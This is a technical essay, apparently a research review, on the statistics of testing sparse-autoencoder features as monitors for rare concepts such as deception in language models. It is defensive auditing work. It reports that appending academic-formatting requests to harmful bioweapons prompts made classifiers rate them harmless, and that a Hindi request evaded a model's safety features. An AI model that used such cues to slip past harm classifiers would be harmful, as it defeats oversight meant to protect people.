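The researchers often found other features that seemed to cover text a highlighted feature had missed. One of these, for example, fired very close to the word "brain". Relevant snippets also seemed to fall into several types, each of which activated a different group of features. An auditor might therefore do better to watch a group of features than a single one, but the group would raise more false alarms. Ten features with the false positive rate of the one in the worked table could raise up to 2,000 false alarms. Even if they caught all 1,000 real cases,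 their combined precision could be as low as one third. Anthropic also found no combination of interpretable features that accounted for every clear instance of a concept.

### A bad feature or a bad label

When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, either the feature is unreliable or the label is too broad. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures of automated labelling, notes that a low score doesn't show which is the case.

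Labels that are too broad seem to be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the sample, a language model will probably label the feature "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score on similar text. To see how often this happens, the researchers had language models turn some features' labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with where the features fired. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it doesn't work for concepts such as deception, which no search pattern can express.

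It matters which explanation is right, because an auditor can replace a bad label but has to find a different signal if the feature itself is unreliable. The feature fails as an alarm for the concept its current label names in both cases.

### What 160,000 snippets can show

The table shows what a search of this size would yield for a feature that truly fires on 80% of relevant snippets. The last column shows the results if the judge finds every relevant snippet but also wrongly marks one in 10,000 irrelevant snippets as relevant, and the feature does not fire on those wrongly marked snippets.

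| Prevalence | Relevant snippets expected | Standard error of sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity with judge's mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 1 point | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 160 | 3 points | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 10 points | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | No usable estimate | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 | No usable estimate | 0.8% |

The concept in the worked example has a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, so the search would have a 20% chance of finding no real cases. For a concept ten times rarer, the chance would be 85%. Finding no cases would only put the upper bound on prevalence at about 1 in 53,000.

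At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, half the snippets the judge marks as relevant would be mistakes, and a good feature would seem to miss most cases. This probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result, because people spot-checked the snippets the feature missed and agreed that many were highly relevant. These mistakes are also easy to fix at this scale, because the judge would mark only about 32 snippets, which a person could reread in half an hour. The cases the judge fails to recognise are a bigger problem, because they are left out of the calculation. If those cases are subtle, and the feature also tends to miss subtle cases, its measured sensitivity will be too high.

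Later studies have covered many more features, but often with less text. Anthropic's 160,000 snippets contained about 20 million tokens, whereas *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses about 500,000 tokens to write labels and another 500,000 to test them. The test uses up to 50 firing examples per feature, and a feature has to fire about once in 10,000 tokens to supply all 50. The feature in the worked example would be expected to fire 0.04 times in that text. Tian and colleagues use a lower cut-off, but it also favours common features. They consider searching existing text less scalable than generating new text.

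Some researchers use features to describe large amounts of text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of features that tended to fire on the same documents in samples of 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 general texts. A language model then checked part of each sample to see whether the labelled concepts occurred together. They generally did, and more strongly than the pairs a language model had proposed from reading the text. This is good evidence that features can reveal patterns in a dataset, but a label accurate enough for that can still miss most instances of a rare concept.

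The SAE in the same study came from the company Goodfire and had 65,536 features, but only 61,521 had published labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire had removed a significant portion of the harmful features, which are the ones an auditor would most want to find.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

Sometimes a concept has no feature to test. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. To check for a feature, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet short prompts ending in the concept's name and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote explanations of these features, and a person judged whether any of them singled out the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The three SAEs had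 different thresholds, but the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a feature nearly matched once the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live features.

The smallest SAE had about 1 million live features, the middle one 2.7 million and the largest 12 million. If each snippet containing the concept in the worked example mentions it once, the concept occurs about once in 12.8 million tokens. At that frequency, it has a roughly even chance of having a feature in the largest SAE and a much lower chance in the other two.

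The rule is only approximate. The researchers counted names by searching for each one with a space on either side, so their count for the element lead also included the verb. They also chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, and an auditor can't count deception by searching for a single word. The SAEs' training text was very similar to the model's, so it isn't clear which of the two a concept has to be common in.

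An auditor who finds no feature for a concept has only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. Broader features can make up for a missing one. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

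In the July update, Chris Olah of Anthropic estimated how many features the SAE might be missing. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Olah calls the missing features the dark matter of neural networks and thinks that, without a breakthrough, it may be impossible to find features below some frequency. However, the estimate is based on what information the model has, and the model could represent the coffee shops as combinations of broader features, like New York City.

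A larger SAE might find some of the missing concepts, but if each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger SAEs may also learn narrower combinations of concepts, not just the concepts that smaller ones lack. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for the rare concepts of a particular domain, which seems more practical for an auditor who already knows what to look for.

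Results on artificial data look better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check which ones an SAE recovers. On this benchmark, the method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* recovered even the rarest quarter of features with an F1 score of about 0.95 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity). But the lowest base firing probability in the benchmark is 5 in 10,000, which is thousands of times how often the concept in the worked example occurs per token.

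### Features that never fire

The number of features counted as live depends on how much text they are tested on. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. On that test, 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. By the rule of three, a feature that never fires in 10 million tokens could still fire as often as about once in 3.3 million tokens. That is about 1 in 26,000 snippets, nearly four times the firing rate of the feature in the worked example.

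A feature that fires once in a million tokens would almost never count as dead by this test. The chance of being counted as dead rises to 37% for a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens and 90% for one that fires once in 100 million. These figures assume that firings are independent. If they come in bursts, a working feature is even more likely to look dead. The roughly 22 million dead features in the largest SAE could therefore include many that work but rarely fire.

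Other features never fire because of a failure in training. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, counts a feature as dead if it never fires on the training documents or queries. In one SAE, an average of 2,713 out of 9,216 features were dead. The average fell to 38 after the researchers added a training term that uses dead features to help correct the remaining reconstruction error. Most of the original dead features must therefore have resulted from the training method, although a revived feature doesn't necessarily represent anything meaningful.

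Extending the scan to see whether more silent features fire is more informative. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) tracks the share of features that have fired at least once as the number of prompts grows. In several SAEs on a model's first layer, that share passed 99% within about 16,000 prompts, but it was lower in deeper layers. If the share is still rising when the scan ends, some of the silent features are merely rare. Finding more of them would also change the estimate from the concept-frequency rule. If a longer scan doubled the number of live features in the largest SAE, the rule would put the even-odds point at once in 24 million tokens instead of 12 million.

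### Averages over features

Many studies summarise an SAE by testing a random selection of its features and averaging their interpretability scores. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 research update that this can mislead, because it counts a feature that fires constantly the same as one that hardly ever does. They suggest weighting each score s by the feature's firing rate r:

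weighted average = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …) ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + …)

A deliberately bad SAE illustrates the problem. Most of its features each fire on one pair of words, which makes them easy to label, while a small group of uninterpretable features does all the reconstruction. If 99,000 word-pair features each score 1, and 1,000 uninterpretable features score 0 and fire on every token, the ordinary average is 0.99. But at most one word-pair feature fires on any token, while all 1,000 uninterpretable features do, so the average weighted by how often each feature fires is at most about 0.001.

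The choice of average also affected the results for real SAEs. Smith and colleagues compared several types trained on a Gemma 2 chat model. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as more features fired per token. Features that fired more often also tended to be less interpretable.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* repeats the comparison on a larger scale, with more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. It ranks features by their average share of the total activation, which depends on how strongly they fire as well as how often. The test gave a language model a feature's label and three texts to put in order of activation. The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small and was not significant for two of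 the seven SAE designs, but it persisted when the researchers compared features with similar firing rates.

Weighting features by how often they fire makes sense for measuring how much of a model's ordinary activity an SAE explains, but it doesn't help an auditor check one rare feature. If 100 features fire on a typical token, the feature in the worked example would get less than a billionth of the weight, so its score could fall from perfect to zero without visibly changing the weighted average. The unweighted average would hardly change either, so the auditor has to test that feature separately.

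Even a separate test can be uninformative if its examples are chosen at random. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens, but is labeled only as Socrates. The feature has a 90% chance of never firing in a random sample of 1,000 tokens. A judge using the label would correctly predict that the feature won't fire nearly every time, and so would a judge using almost any other label for something rare.

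## What selected and written examples can show

Random samples of ordinary text contain too few examples of a rare concept to show how often a feature misses it. In a case-control design, an auditor collects texts with the concept and texts without it separately, and chooses how many of each to use. Sensitivity, the share of texts with the concept that the feature detects, can then be measured with far fewer texts. But the sample doesn't reflect how common the concept is, and the concept may be easier to detect in the chosen texts than in the texts the feature will be used on.

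### Cases and controls

Epidemiologists use this design because following a random group of people until enough of them develop a rare disease would take too long. They recruit people who already have the disease (cases) and compare them with people who don't (controls). King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend the same approach for studying wars. Their dataset had 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. Keeping every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little information and can save about 99% of the variable cost of collecting new data.

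Most of the information comes from the cases. In a logistic regression, which predicts the probability π of an event from other measurements, each observation contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), which is largest when π is one half and close to zero for pairs of countries that were never likely to fight. King and Zeng therefore see little benefit in collecting more than about two to five controls per case. Their advice is for estimating how strongly each measurement predicts the event, but an auditor who wants to bound a false positive rate needs far more controls.

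A researcher can estimate the feature's sensitivity from the cases and its false positive rate from the controls, but can't estimate the prevalence or the precision from either or both, because the researcher chose the ratio of cases to controls. Suppose an auditor keeps all 1,000 concept snippets from the worked table but only one in 1,000 of the other snippets. The feature would fire on 800 of the cases and, on average, 0.2 of the controls. Its precision in this sample would be 99.98% instead of 80%.

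To get the real precision, the auditor has to bring in the prevalence from another source. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds that a firing is correct = (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate) × odds of the concept

For the worked feature, the first term is 0.8 divided by 2 in a million, or 400,000. Multiplying this by the odds of the concept, about 1 in 100,000, gives odds of 4 to 1 that a firing is correct, which is a precision of 80%. Any error in the prevalence changes these odds by the same factor. If the concept were ten times rarer than the auditor thought, the odds would be 0.4 to 1 and the precision 29%.

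### The odds ratio and the intercept correction

One summary of the table doesn't depend on how many controls the auditor keeps. It is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

where a and c are the cases on which the feature fires and stays silent, and b and d are the controls on which it fires and stays silent. In the worked table this is about 2 million. Keeping one control in 1,000 divides both b and d by 1,000, so the ratio doesn't change. It is also the same whether one compares the odds of firing with and without the concept or the odds of the concept with and without a firing. Epidemiologists can therefore start from people who are already ill and still learn how much an exposure raises the odds of illness.

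But a large odds ratio doesn't guarantee good precision. If the concept occurred in one snippet in 100 million, only about one in 250 firings would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

An auditor who wants to combine several features into one alarm can use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the features' strengths:

ln(odds of the concept) = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …

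Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit this model to case-control data as if they had sampled people at random. The weights β₁, β₂ and so on still estimate the right odds ratios, and their standard errors are valid in large samples. Only the intercept β₀ is wrong, because it absorbs the artificial proportion of cases. King and Zeng give the correction:

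corrected β₀ = fitted β₀ − ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the prevalence in the population and ȳ is the share of cases in the sample. With 400 cases, 1,000 controls and a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the correction subtracts about 10.6, which divides all the predicted odds by 40,000. A text that the uncorrected model rates as 99.9% likely to contain the concept is really 2.4% likely to contain it. If the prevalence is one in a million, the figure is 0.25%.

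The correction doesn't change the order in which the model ranks texts, so an auditor who only wants to read the highest-scoring ones can skip it. It matters when the auditor has to decide how alarming a given score is. King and Zeng usually prefer to weight cases and controls differently, because that method is more robust when the regression has the wrong form. In this example a control would count 40,000 times as much as a case. An auditor has to know τ to use either method.

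### What 400 positives and 1,000 controls establish

If the auditor writes 400 snippets that contain the concept and the feature fires on 320 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points each way. Finding 400 such snippets by random reading would have taken about 40 million labels.

This holds only if the snippets are independent. If a language model wrote them ten at a time and the correlation within each batch was 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. The 400 snippets would then provide as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the margin would widen to nearly 7 points.

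The auditor also runs the feature on 1,000 controls and it never fires. By the rule of three, its false positive rate is below 0.3%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that bound guarantees a precision of only 0.27%, or about one correct firing in 375. The table gives the guaranteed precision for different numbers of controls, assuming the feature fires on none of them and its sensitivity is exactly 0.8.

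| Controls, all silent | Upper bound on false positive rate | Precision if half of texts contain the concept | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.6% | 21% | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.96% | 73% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | over 99.99% | 96% | 21% |
| 375,000 | 0.0008% | over 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002% | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 80% |

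Guaranteeing that half of firings are correct takes about 375,000 controls with no firings. The worked feature would pass that test only 47% of the time, even though its true precision is 80%, because it would fire wrongly 0.75 times on average in that many controls.

Controls are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary text lacks a rare concept. The auditor can scan random snippets without labelling them first and read only those on which the feature fires. In 375,000 snippets, the feature would fire on about four, mostly correctly. But an auditor who can scan that much text can probably also scan 10 million snippets and measure precision directly by reading 100 firings. For a rare feature, a case-control design is therefore mainly useful for measuring sensitivity.

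### Matched pairs

The choice of controls also affects the result. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its controls from the general population. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the controls in having sought medical care and found the right specialist. An auditor would make the same mistake by comparing deceptive texts written by a language model with harmless texts from the web, because a feature that responds to the model's writing style would appear to detect deception.

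One solution is to rewrite each positive example to remove the concept and keep everything else the same. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe-SAIL* with 10,000 pairs of queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror. A language model removed the concept from each query while keeping the wording as close as possible. The researchers used the pairs to select features in SAEs trained on the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and published explanations for 1,758 safety-related features.

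To pass the filter, a feature had to fire on more than 20% of the queries with the concept, and more than 75% of its firings had to be on those queries. The second figure is the feature's precision when half of all texts contain the concept. A feature that barely passed would fire on nearly 7% of the rewritten queries. If it fired at the same rate on ordinary text, and 1 text in 100,000 contained the concept, about one firing in 33,000 would be correct.

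Its real precision would probably be much higher than that, because the rewrites are deliberately close to the concept and most ordinary text is not. The filter is a reasonable way to find candidates for further study, but it can't show how many false alarms those candidates would raise.

The rewrites can also leave in the concept they are meant to remove. In one published pair, the original text reports a fatal knife attack and police shooting. The rewrite is milder and was meant to contain no criminal offence, but a man still takes a hostage in it. A feature for crime should fire on both texts, but the filter would count firing on the rewrite against the feature.

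Weng and colleagues also ran a smaller test, in which they asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, 20 invented ones with similar-looking addresses and 20 ordinary ones while recording three features whose labels concerned adult content. One feature responded much more to the real pornographic sites than to the others, which suggests that it tracked what the model knew about a site. The other two seemed to respond to patterns in the addresses. A test that used only ordinary websites as controls might not have distinguished these two from the first. All three features barely fired on OnlyFans, although the model confidently classified it as adult content.

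### Texts that resemble a feature's own examples

Writing positive examples requires a definition of the concept, and a feature's label may define it poorly. Tian and colleagues did not use labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages: the ten on which it fired most strongly and five others drawn with a preference for strong firings. Each passage contained the token where the feature fired and up to ten tokens on either side. They gave the passages to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write new texts that shared what the passages had in common and varied in the same ways. They then measured the share of ten new texts on which the feature fired. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

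A low score could mean that the language model had written poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the new texts came from. Of 62 generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire, the judges rated 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They rated 83% of 24 real examples indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The imitations were therefore good, though with samples this small, the true difference between imitations and real examples in the share rated indistinguishable could be as large as about 20 percentage points.

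The generated texts were also slightly less varied than real ones. Pairs of generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for pairs of real examples. The position of the relevant words may have caused some failures, because features failed more often when those words came near the start of a text. This might explain why three of the eight clearly interpretable features that never fired on their generated texts failed to do so.

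Ten texts are too few to judge one feature. If it fires on five of them, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 19% to 81%. If it fires on all ten, the interval still extends down to 69%. When many features are tested, some will score badly by chance. If all 1,347 interpretable features had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would have fired on half their texts or fewer, compared with the 82 that Tian and colleagues found. Chance is a poor explanation for the 23 features that fired on two texts or fewer, because at a true sensitivity of 80% there would probably be none.

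The averages are more reliable because they combine hundreds of features. In 29 SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in the SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of texts missed roughly doubled. The decline persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often features fired, and also appeared in seven SAE designs on two models. This is a problem for audits because a rare concept is unlikely to get its own feature unless the SAE is wide.

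The minimum of 15 firings still excludes the features that matter most in an audit. Even the rarest features in the study fired about 96 times as often as the one in the worked example. This limitation is easy to remove, because scanning about 192 million tokens would yield 15 firings of the example feature without extra labelling.

The second filter, which is harder to avoid, removed features that stopped firing on more than a tenth of their own passages when those were shortened. In the appendix, which covers 112 smaller SAEs, the filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. It is fair, because a feature that needs more context can't be expected to fire on a fragment. But whether a statement is a lie often depends on something said much earlier, so the filter could easily remove a good feature for deception.

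Even a perfect score would apply only to texts like the ones that activate the feature. The sliver feature from the first section could fire on all ten imitations and still miss 96% of the concept. An auditor can use this test to reject an unreliable feature, but measuring how much of the concept a feature covers requires examples that weren't drawn from its firings.

### A bioweapons classifier that learned the formatting

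Written examples can mislead even when a classifier performs well on them, as a 2024 experiment at Anthropic shows. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, some using SAE features and others using the model's raw activations. The training prompts and most of the test sets were synthetic, but one test set was labelled "human". The team asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

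With a million-feature SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt did best on the synthetic test sets, but classifiers that used raw activations did slightly better on the human set. In one comparison, adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved performance on every test set except the human one. An auditor with only synthetic prompts would have chosen a feature-based classifier and overestimated the benefit of the added text.

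The researchers found one likely reason by looking at which features mattered most to the classifier. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in its training data that was unrelated to whether a request was dangerous.

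To test how much this mattered, the researchers added each of three formatting requests to the end of 300 harmful prompts, making 900 altered prompts. The classifiers had rated the originals as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all the altered versions as harmless, although the dangerous request was still there. The classifier based on raw activations failed in the same way as the one based on features. When the researchers removed the formatting feature and retrained, performance fell on several of the synthetic sets but stayed the same on the human set, as one would expect if the cue existed only in synthetic text.

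Holding back some of the synthetic prompts for testing wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those prompts contained the same cue. The features helped because they let the team read what the classifier was relying on. A similar attack the team tried to build from the raw activations alone was much less effective.

Features also did better on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Like sensitivity, it doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still be hard to use. With an AUC of 0.96, on average 4% of harmless prompts score above a randomly chosen harmful one. If one prompt in 100,000 were harmful, a reviewer who started with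 the highest scores would read about 4,000 harmless prompts on average before reaching it.

### Training an SAE on selected text

Selected text can also help when a rare concept has no feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* starts with a small set of examples, called seed data, searches a large corpus for similar text, and continues training an existing SAE on what it finds. In the physics experiment, a search with 9,200 tokens of seed data found 13.9 million tokens of training text. The SAE trained on this text had features associated with more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given the same amount of extra training on general text.

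In principle, if the search made a concept a thousand times more common in the training text, and the concept-frequency rule from Templeton and colleagues still held for that text, the SAE would need only a thousandth as many live features.

The paper also changes what the training minimises. Ordinary training reduces the average error, to which rare concepts contribute little. The alternative, called tilted training, minimises

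(1/t) × ln[average of exp(t × error)]

where a larger t gives more weight to the texts with the largest errors. At t close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the single worst error. Tilted SAEs covered more of the rare words, but their features were broader. They are better suited to noticing that something unusual is present than to identifying exactly what it is.

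In a practical test, the researchers used the specialised SAEs to remove information about gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately was 88.5%, compared with 76% using ordinary SAEs. Most of that advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier afterwards, as accuracy was then 89.5% with the specialised SAEs and 89% with the ordinary ones. The experiments covered physics, toxic text and biographies. The paper suggests using specialised SAEs to detect deception but doesn't test this.

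Weng and colleagues also trained their SAEs on text about the risks they wanted to study. The SAE that allowed 20 active features per token yielded 366 safety-related features, the one that allowed 200 yielded 1,160, and the one that allowed 2,000 yielded none. An auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous topic may therefore just need to train the SAE differently. The features Weng and colleagues found don't cover deception either, though the paper lists deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, as a possible extension.

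The results depend on the seed data, as *Decoding Dark Matter* acknowledges. Repeated training on the physics seed text improved the SAE on similar papers but made it worse on physics questions in another format. If an auditor's seed examples of deception were all blatant lies, the search would find more blatant lies and the SAE would learn features for them. A test set from the same source would give those features high scores, so the test examples need to come from a different source.

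### Spectrum bias

Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. A test that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers looks better than it will in a clinic, where many patients have mild disease or another condition that resembles it. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue tests for a stomach bacterium, notes that doctors widely recognise that precision depends on prevalence but often overlook that sensitivity depends on case severity.

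Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) estimated the size of the effect in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, which covers 487 studies of medical tests. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls reported odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those from studies of ordinary groups of patients. If all of that inflation were in the sensitivity, a measured sensitivity of 80% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 45%. But only five studies used this design, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so on average the design could understate accuracy modestly, exaggerate it enormously, or fall anywhere in between. The inflation was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

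Other case-control studies had odds ratios only 1.1 times as high, again with a wide interval, so collecting cases and controls separately seems less risky than choosing extreme ones.

The false positive rate can change too. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have a lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate when used where the disease is rare (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). Similarly, a feature developed on blatant positives and closely matched controls would probably produce fewer false alarms and more misses on ordinary text. The misses matter more to an auditor who relies on the feature to rule out a behaviour.

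Language models asked to write examples of deception are likely to produce obvious ones, in which someone announces a plan to lie or the narrator explains that a character is hiding something. A model that deceives a user has no reason to announce it. This may be why most of the deception features did not fire during the lies in the social deduction game described earlier.

Language can have the same effect. Weng and colleagues describe a malicious request in Hindi that the model failed to refuse, and on which the relevant safety features fired weakly or not at all. An auditor who wrote positives only in English would have missed this. Anthropic's classifiers worked well on translated text, so an auditor can't assume either result.

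Written examples can also be harder for a feature to detect than real conversations. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifiers did worse when the prompts lacked the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's, because the model had learned to expect them. A feature might likewise fail to fire on a written example only because the format is unfamiliar, in which case the test would underestimate its sensitivity in real conversations.

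### When written examples are the only ones

People usually defend written examples by pointing out that auditors often have nothing else. A behaviour may never have occurred, and nobody should wait for a real attempt to build a biological weapon before testing an alarm for it. This is a good reason to use written examples, and medicine offers some support. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005) say in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* that extreme cases may be an advantage when researchers first investigate a new test. But they want case-control studies used for an overall evaluation to resemble the ordinary mix of patients as closely as possible.

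Failures on easy examples are the most informative for an auditor. If a feature fires on only 5 of 20 blatant, properly formatted examples, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity on such text lies below 50%, and it is unlikely to do better on subtle cases. The auditor can reject it after an afternoon's work. If it fires on all 20, the auditor still doesn't know how well it detects subtle cases.

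The simplest way to check for spectrum bias is to grade the positives by difficulty, before looking at where the feature fires, and report sensitivity for each grade. Suppose 300 of the 400 written positives are blatant and 100 are subtle, and the feature fires on 95% of the blatant ones and 35% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, but if four in five real cases are subtle, its sensitivity in use will be 47%. An auditor who doesn't know the real mix can report sensitivity for several plausible ones. With only 100 subtle examples, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so it would be sensible to write more of them.

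A similar check works on data that already include difficult cases. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* starts with a random sample of a population, removes the 241 observations with borderline results on a reference test, and recalculates accuracy on the 615 clear ones. An auditor could do the same using the judge's ratings of how clearly each text contains the concept. If removing the unclear texts raises sensitivity considerably, a test made up only of clear examples would have overstated it.

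The auditor can also have different people and language models write the examples, and keep one source entirely for testing. If sensitivity falls sharply on that source, the feature may depend on the style of the others. The auditor can also add a suspected cue to the positive examples, as Bricken and colleagues did with formatting, to see whether it changes the result. Neither check can reveal a weakness that all the sources share, such as a tendency to make deception obvious.

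Real cases are the best check, and an auditor needs only a few to detect a large gap between a feature's sensitivity on written examples and on real ones. If sensitivity were 80% on both, the feature would fire on three or fewer of ten real cases less than once in 1,000 times. Smaller gaps take more cases to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the auditor would need about 50 real cases alongside the 400 written ones. The real cases have to come from incident reports, other monitoring or another search that doesn't use the feature, because cases found through its firings can't include any that it missed.

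## Finding the cases a feature misses

An auditor reading snippets at random would need decades to find a useful number of the example feature's 200 misses, and written examples may not resemble those misses. It is more practical to use a second detector, such as a keyword search or another classifier, to choose which snippets to read from those where the feature didn't fire. The auditor can then estimate the feature's sensitivity from a month or two of reading, but can guarantee little about its true value.

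### Verification bias

Doctors have a similar problem because they usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients who test positive. For example, they recommend a prostate biopsy to men whose blood level of the protein PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about cancers in men below it. Sensitivity calculated only from the patients who had a biopsy will be too high, an error called verification bias.

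*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

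Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are typical of those who didn't. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 among the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

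This bias is most extreme when an auditor reads only the snippets on which a feature fires. In the worked example, reading all 1,000 firings would turn up 800 real cases, all caught by the feature, so the feature would seem to miss nothing. The auditor couldn't correct for this without labels from snippets on which the feature doesn't fire. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this for any filter that selects items for review. The labels on the selected items would be the same even if every other item were relevant, so they can't rule that out.

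Reading a few silent snippets makes a correction possible, but the corrected figure may be very unstable. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A larger heart disease study found 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed that by only about 3 percentage points.

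### Elusion samples

Lawyers check for misses directly. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the other side's requests. The documents the search leaves out are called the null set, and the share of them that are relevant is called the elusion rate. In an elusion test, as the law firm Sidley describes it, reviewers read a random sample of the null set together with the documents they had already read and rejected.

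Auditors have good reason to check for cases a feature misses. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, although 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall (also called sensitivity).

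A traditional size for an elusion sample is 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). According to the decision on FindLaw, one company in a patent dispute over neck-worn cooling fans read 2,397 documents from a null set that apparently held 590,706 and found two relevant ones. Scaled to the full null set, the estimate is about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800.

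A sample this small is nearly useless for a rare concept. If an auditor read 2,399 of the silent snippets in the worked example and found no misses, the full set could still contain about 125,000.

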